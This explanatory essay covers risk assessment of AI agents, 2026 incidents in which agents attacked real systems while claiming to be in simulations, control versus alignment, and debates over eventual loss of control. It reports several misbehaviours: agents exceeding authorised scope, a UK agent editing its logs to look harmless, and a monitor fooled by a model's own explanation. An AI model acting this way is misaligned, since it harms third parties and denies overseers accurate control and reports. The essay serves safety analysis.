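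Securing every tool would be expensive, and the utility doesn't need to do it. A barrier at the pump controls that blocks 90% of these attempts would reduce the yearly chance to about 2%, whichever tool the agent came from. The tools can stay in the ordinary class as long as the barrier works. The barrier is worth recording in each tool's assessment because removing it would raise the risk of all 200 at once.

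### Changes after classification

People find new uses for a tool, connect it to more systems and replace the model. Each change may look too small to matter, but the terms of the expected-harm formula multiply, so small changes can combine into a large one. The ordinary setting with an expected harm of $29,980 shows how:

| Change | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|
| None | $29,980 |
| Three times as many tasks | $89,940 |
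| A new connection raises the severe loss from $1 million to $140 million | $1.42 million |
| Both | $4.26 million |

Neither change alone brings the setting to the $3.33 million threshold, but together they exceed it. A reviewer who compares each version only with the one before could approve both changes. It is safer to compare the current setting with the record used to assign its class, using the review triggers described earlier.

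A setting can also become more dangerous as models grow more capable, even if their access stays the same. The UK institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it acknowledges that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. It now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default, and is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen.

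A review just before deployment may come too early to find problems that appear only in use. Verma and Tkeshelashvili report that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before it used Mythos Preview more widely as an internal agent. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored use, partly because 24 hours is too short to test long-running tasks that involve networks. Verma and Tkeshelashvili argue for staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. Full reauthorisation would be excessive for a library help desk, but its operator could reasonably let permissions expire after a year unless renewed.

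Newer models don't always increase the risk. Anthropic built a simulated copy of the situation in which Mythos 5 had misbehaved. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the later Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that they were in a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about what the improvement means for real use.

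### A security failure or an alignment failure

Researchers disagree about what went wrong in the 2026 incidents, and the answer affects which safeguards ordinary settings need. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) consider the incidents mainly a security problem. They are known for arguing that AI is a powerful but normal technology whose risks society can manage with familiar tools. They agree with security practitioners that OpenAI took inadequate precautions, and they think known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion.

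They think controlling AI agents will still require new research as capabilities advance, and changes inside companies so that staff use the available tools. They also want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. They expect an extra dollar spent on control to achieve more than one spent on alignment. They reject the assumption that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic, and would rather defend against specific dangers, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and military AI.

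Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how fast AI could improve at hacking.

Järviniemi and colleagues also see an alignment problem. They found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated, and that other companies' models behaved similarly. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model has reasoned that it is in a simulation. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), UK AISI agrees that test environments must prevent harm however a model behaves, but adds that the alignment failure matters outside tests, because people increasingly give models long tasks without supervision.

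In July, Anthropic described its first three cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept stating that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were misaligned, in that they interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing and were reckless about harm. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the earlier steps, were much more likely to recognise a real system.

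#### Two factors in one product

The two readings are easier to compare with a formula that Bouke uses for each attempt an agent makes:

*chance of a forbidden effect = chance that the agent tries × chance that the environment lets it succeed*

Alignment work mainly reduces the first factor and security work mainly reduces the second. Halving either one halves the result. Bouke cites one study in which agents tried a prohibited action in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%, so the environment stopped them in half of the runs in which they tried. In another, agents tried about as often, in 23 of 25 runs, but the environment let them succeed in only three.

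This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view that good control can achieve a lot even with a badly behaved model. The Hugging Face intrusion and Anthropic's four cases support it too, because none of them would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. The UK case fits their view less well, because the agents misused access the institute had chosen to give them and didn't break out of anything.

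Most ordinary settings resemble the UK test in that respect. An office assistant needs email and a web browser, so its operator can't simply isolate it. But nobody asks an office assistant to carry out a cyberattack, and Anthropic considers these behaviours unlikely without such a request. Anthropic is probably right, but its search of 481 million transcripts supports this only weakly, because the search concentrated on tests and training. The UK institute reports no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

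The two factors also affect each other. Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught its first three cases. Its live blocking monitors caught them reliably, but a new monitor that reviews a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the monitor also accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. A misaligned model can therefore weaken some of its controls, which is a reason not to rely entirely on monitors that judge a model by its own explanations.

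Clear instructions take less work than either research programme. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four cases specified which systems were in scope, and the UK institute had not told its agents to leave real people alone. Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Instructions did less to restrain Mythos 5, so they can't replace limits on access.

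### Whether a vulnerable society must eventually lose control

If organisations keep adding AI systems and giving them more access, the risk may come to depend more on all settings together than on any one of them. Stix and colleagues describe a *state of vulnerability*, in which advanced AI systems have, or could obtain, enough resources, access, permissions and capability to cause a loss of control as soon as something triggers it.

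Stix and colleagues argue that AI capabilities will keep growing and that economic and strategic pressure will lead people to use AI more widely, so society will probably reach this state unless it manages the pressure carefully. A trigger would then be likely to occur eventually, because ordinary malfunctions could still happen even if misalignment were solved. Society is therefore highly likely to face a loss-of-control threat at some point. They conclude that people would have to hold off the danger permanently through limits on deployment, emergency plans, testing and monitoring.

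They don't estimate any probabilities, but "eventually" is a claim about probability. If the chance of a loss of control is *p* each year, and the years are independent, then:

*chance within n years = 1 − (1 − p)^n*

If the yearly chance of a loss of control is constant at 0.1%, the chance over 50 years is about 5%. At 1% a year, it is about 39%. Someone could reasonably call a loss of control within a lifetime unlikely at the lower rate, but not at the higher one. The cumulative chance reaches 50% after about 693 years at 0.1% and about 69 years at 1%.

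The yearly chance probably won't stay constant, and that matters even more over long periods:

| Yearly chance | Within 50 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1% | 5% | Certain |
| Always 1% | 39% | Certain |
| Starts at 0.1% and doubles every ten years | 27% | Certain |
| Starts at 1% and halves every ten years | 18% | 18% |

The last row is a counterexample to the argument. The yearly chance never reaches zero, but it falls quickly enough that the total never rises above about 18%. Stix and colleagues have a good case that nobody can rule out every fault, but this shows only that the yearly chance stays above zero. Their conclusion also requires that the chance not keep falling fast enough to hold the total down. Their own proposal to hold the danger in suspension makes sense only if people can keep the chance low.

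Whether the chance falls depends largely on whether people learn from small failures before a large one happens. Kapoor and Narayanan are fairly optimistic. They point out that the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their tracks, and that even small harms provoked a fierce reaction. OpenAI responded by delaying its most advanced training runs, isolating the model mainly responsible and tightening its safeguards. But it had seen warning signs in May, and the intrusion still followed in July. The UK institute's agent also edited its earlier activity to look harmless, so people may not always be able to rely on agents hiding their tracks badly.

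As with a single setting, a clean record would be weak evidence about the yearly rate. The chance of fifty years without a loss of control would be 95% at a yearly rate of 0.1%, and still 61% at 1%.

The argument also depends on what "loss of control" means. A 1% yearly chance of a Bounded event that costs $1.4 billion has an expected harm of $14 million a year, about a tenth of the figure for the single high-stakes setting above. A 0.1% yearly chance of human extinction, which Stix and colleagues estimate would cost $543.5 trillion, has an expected harm of $543.5 billion a year. People could also recover from the Bounded event and use what they learned to lower the rate, which would be impossible after extinction.
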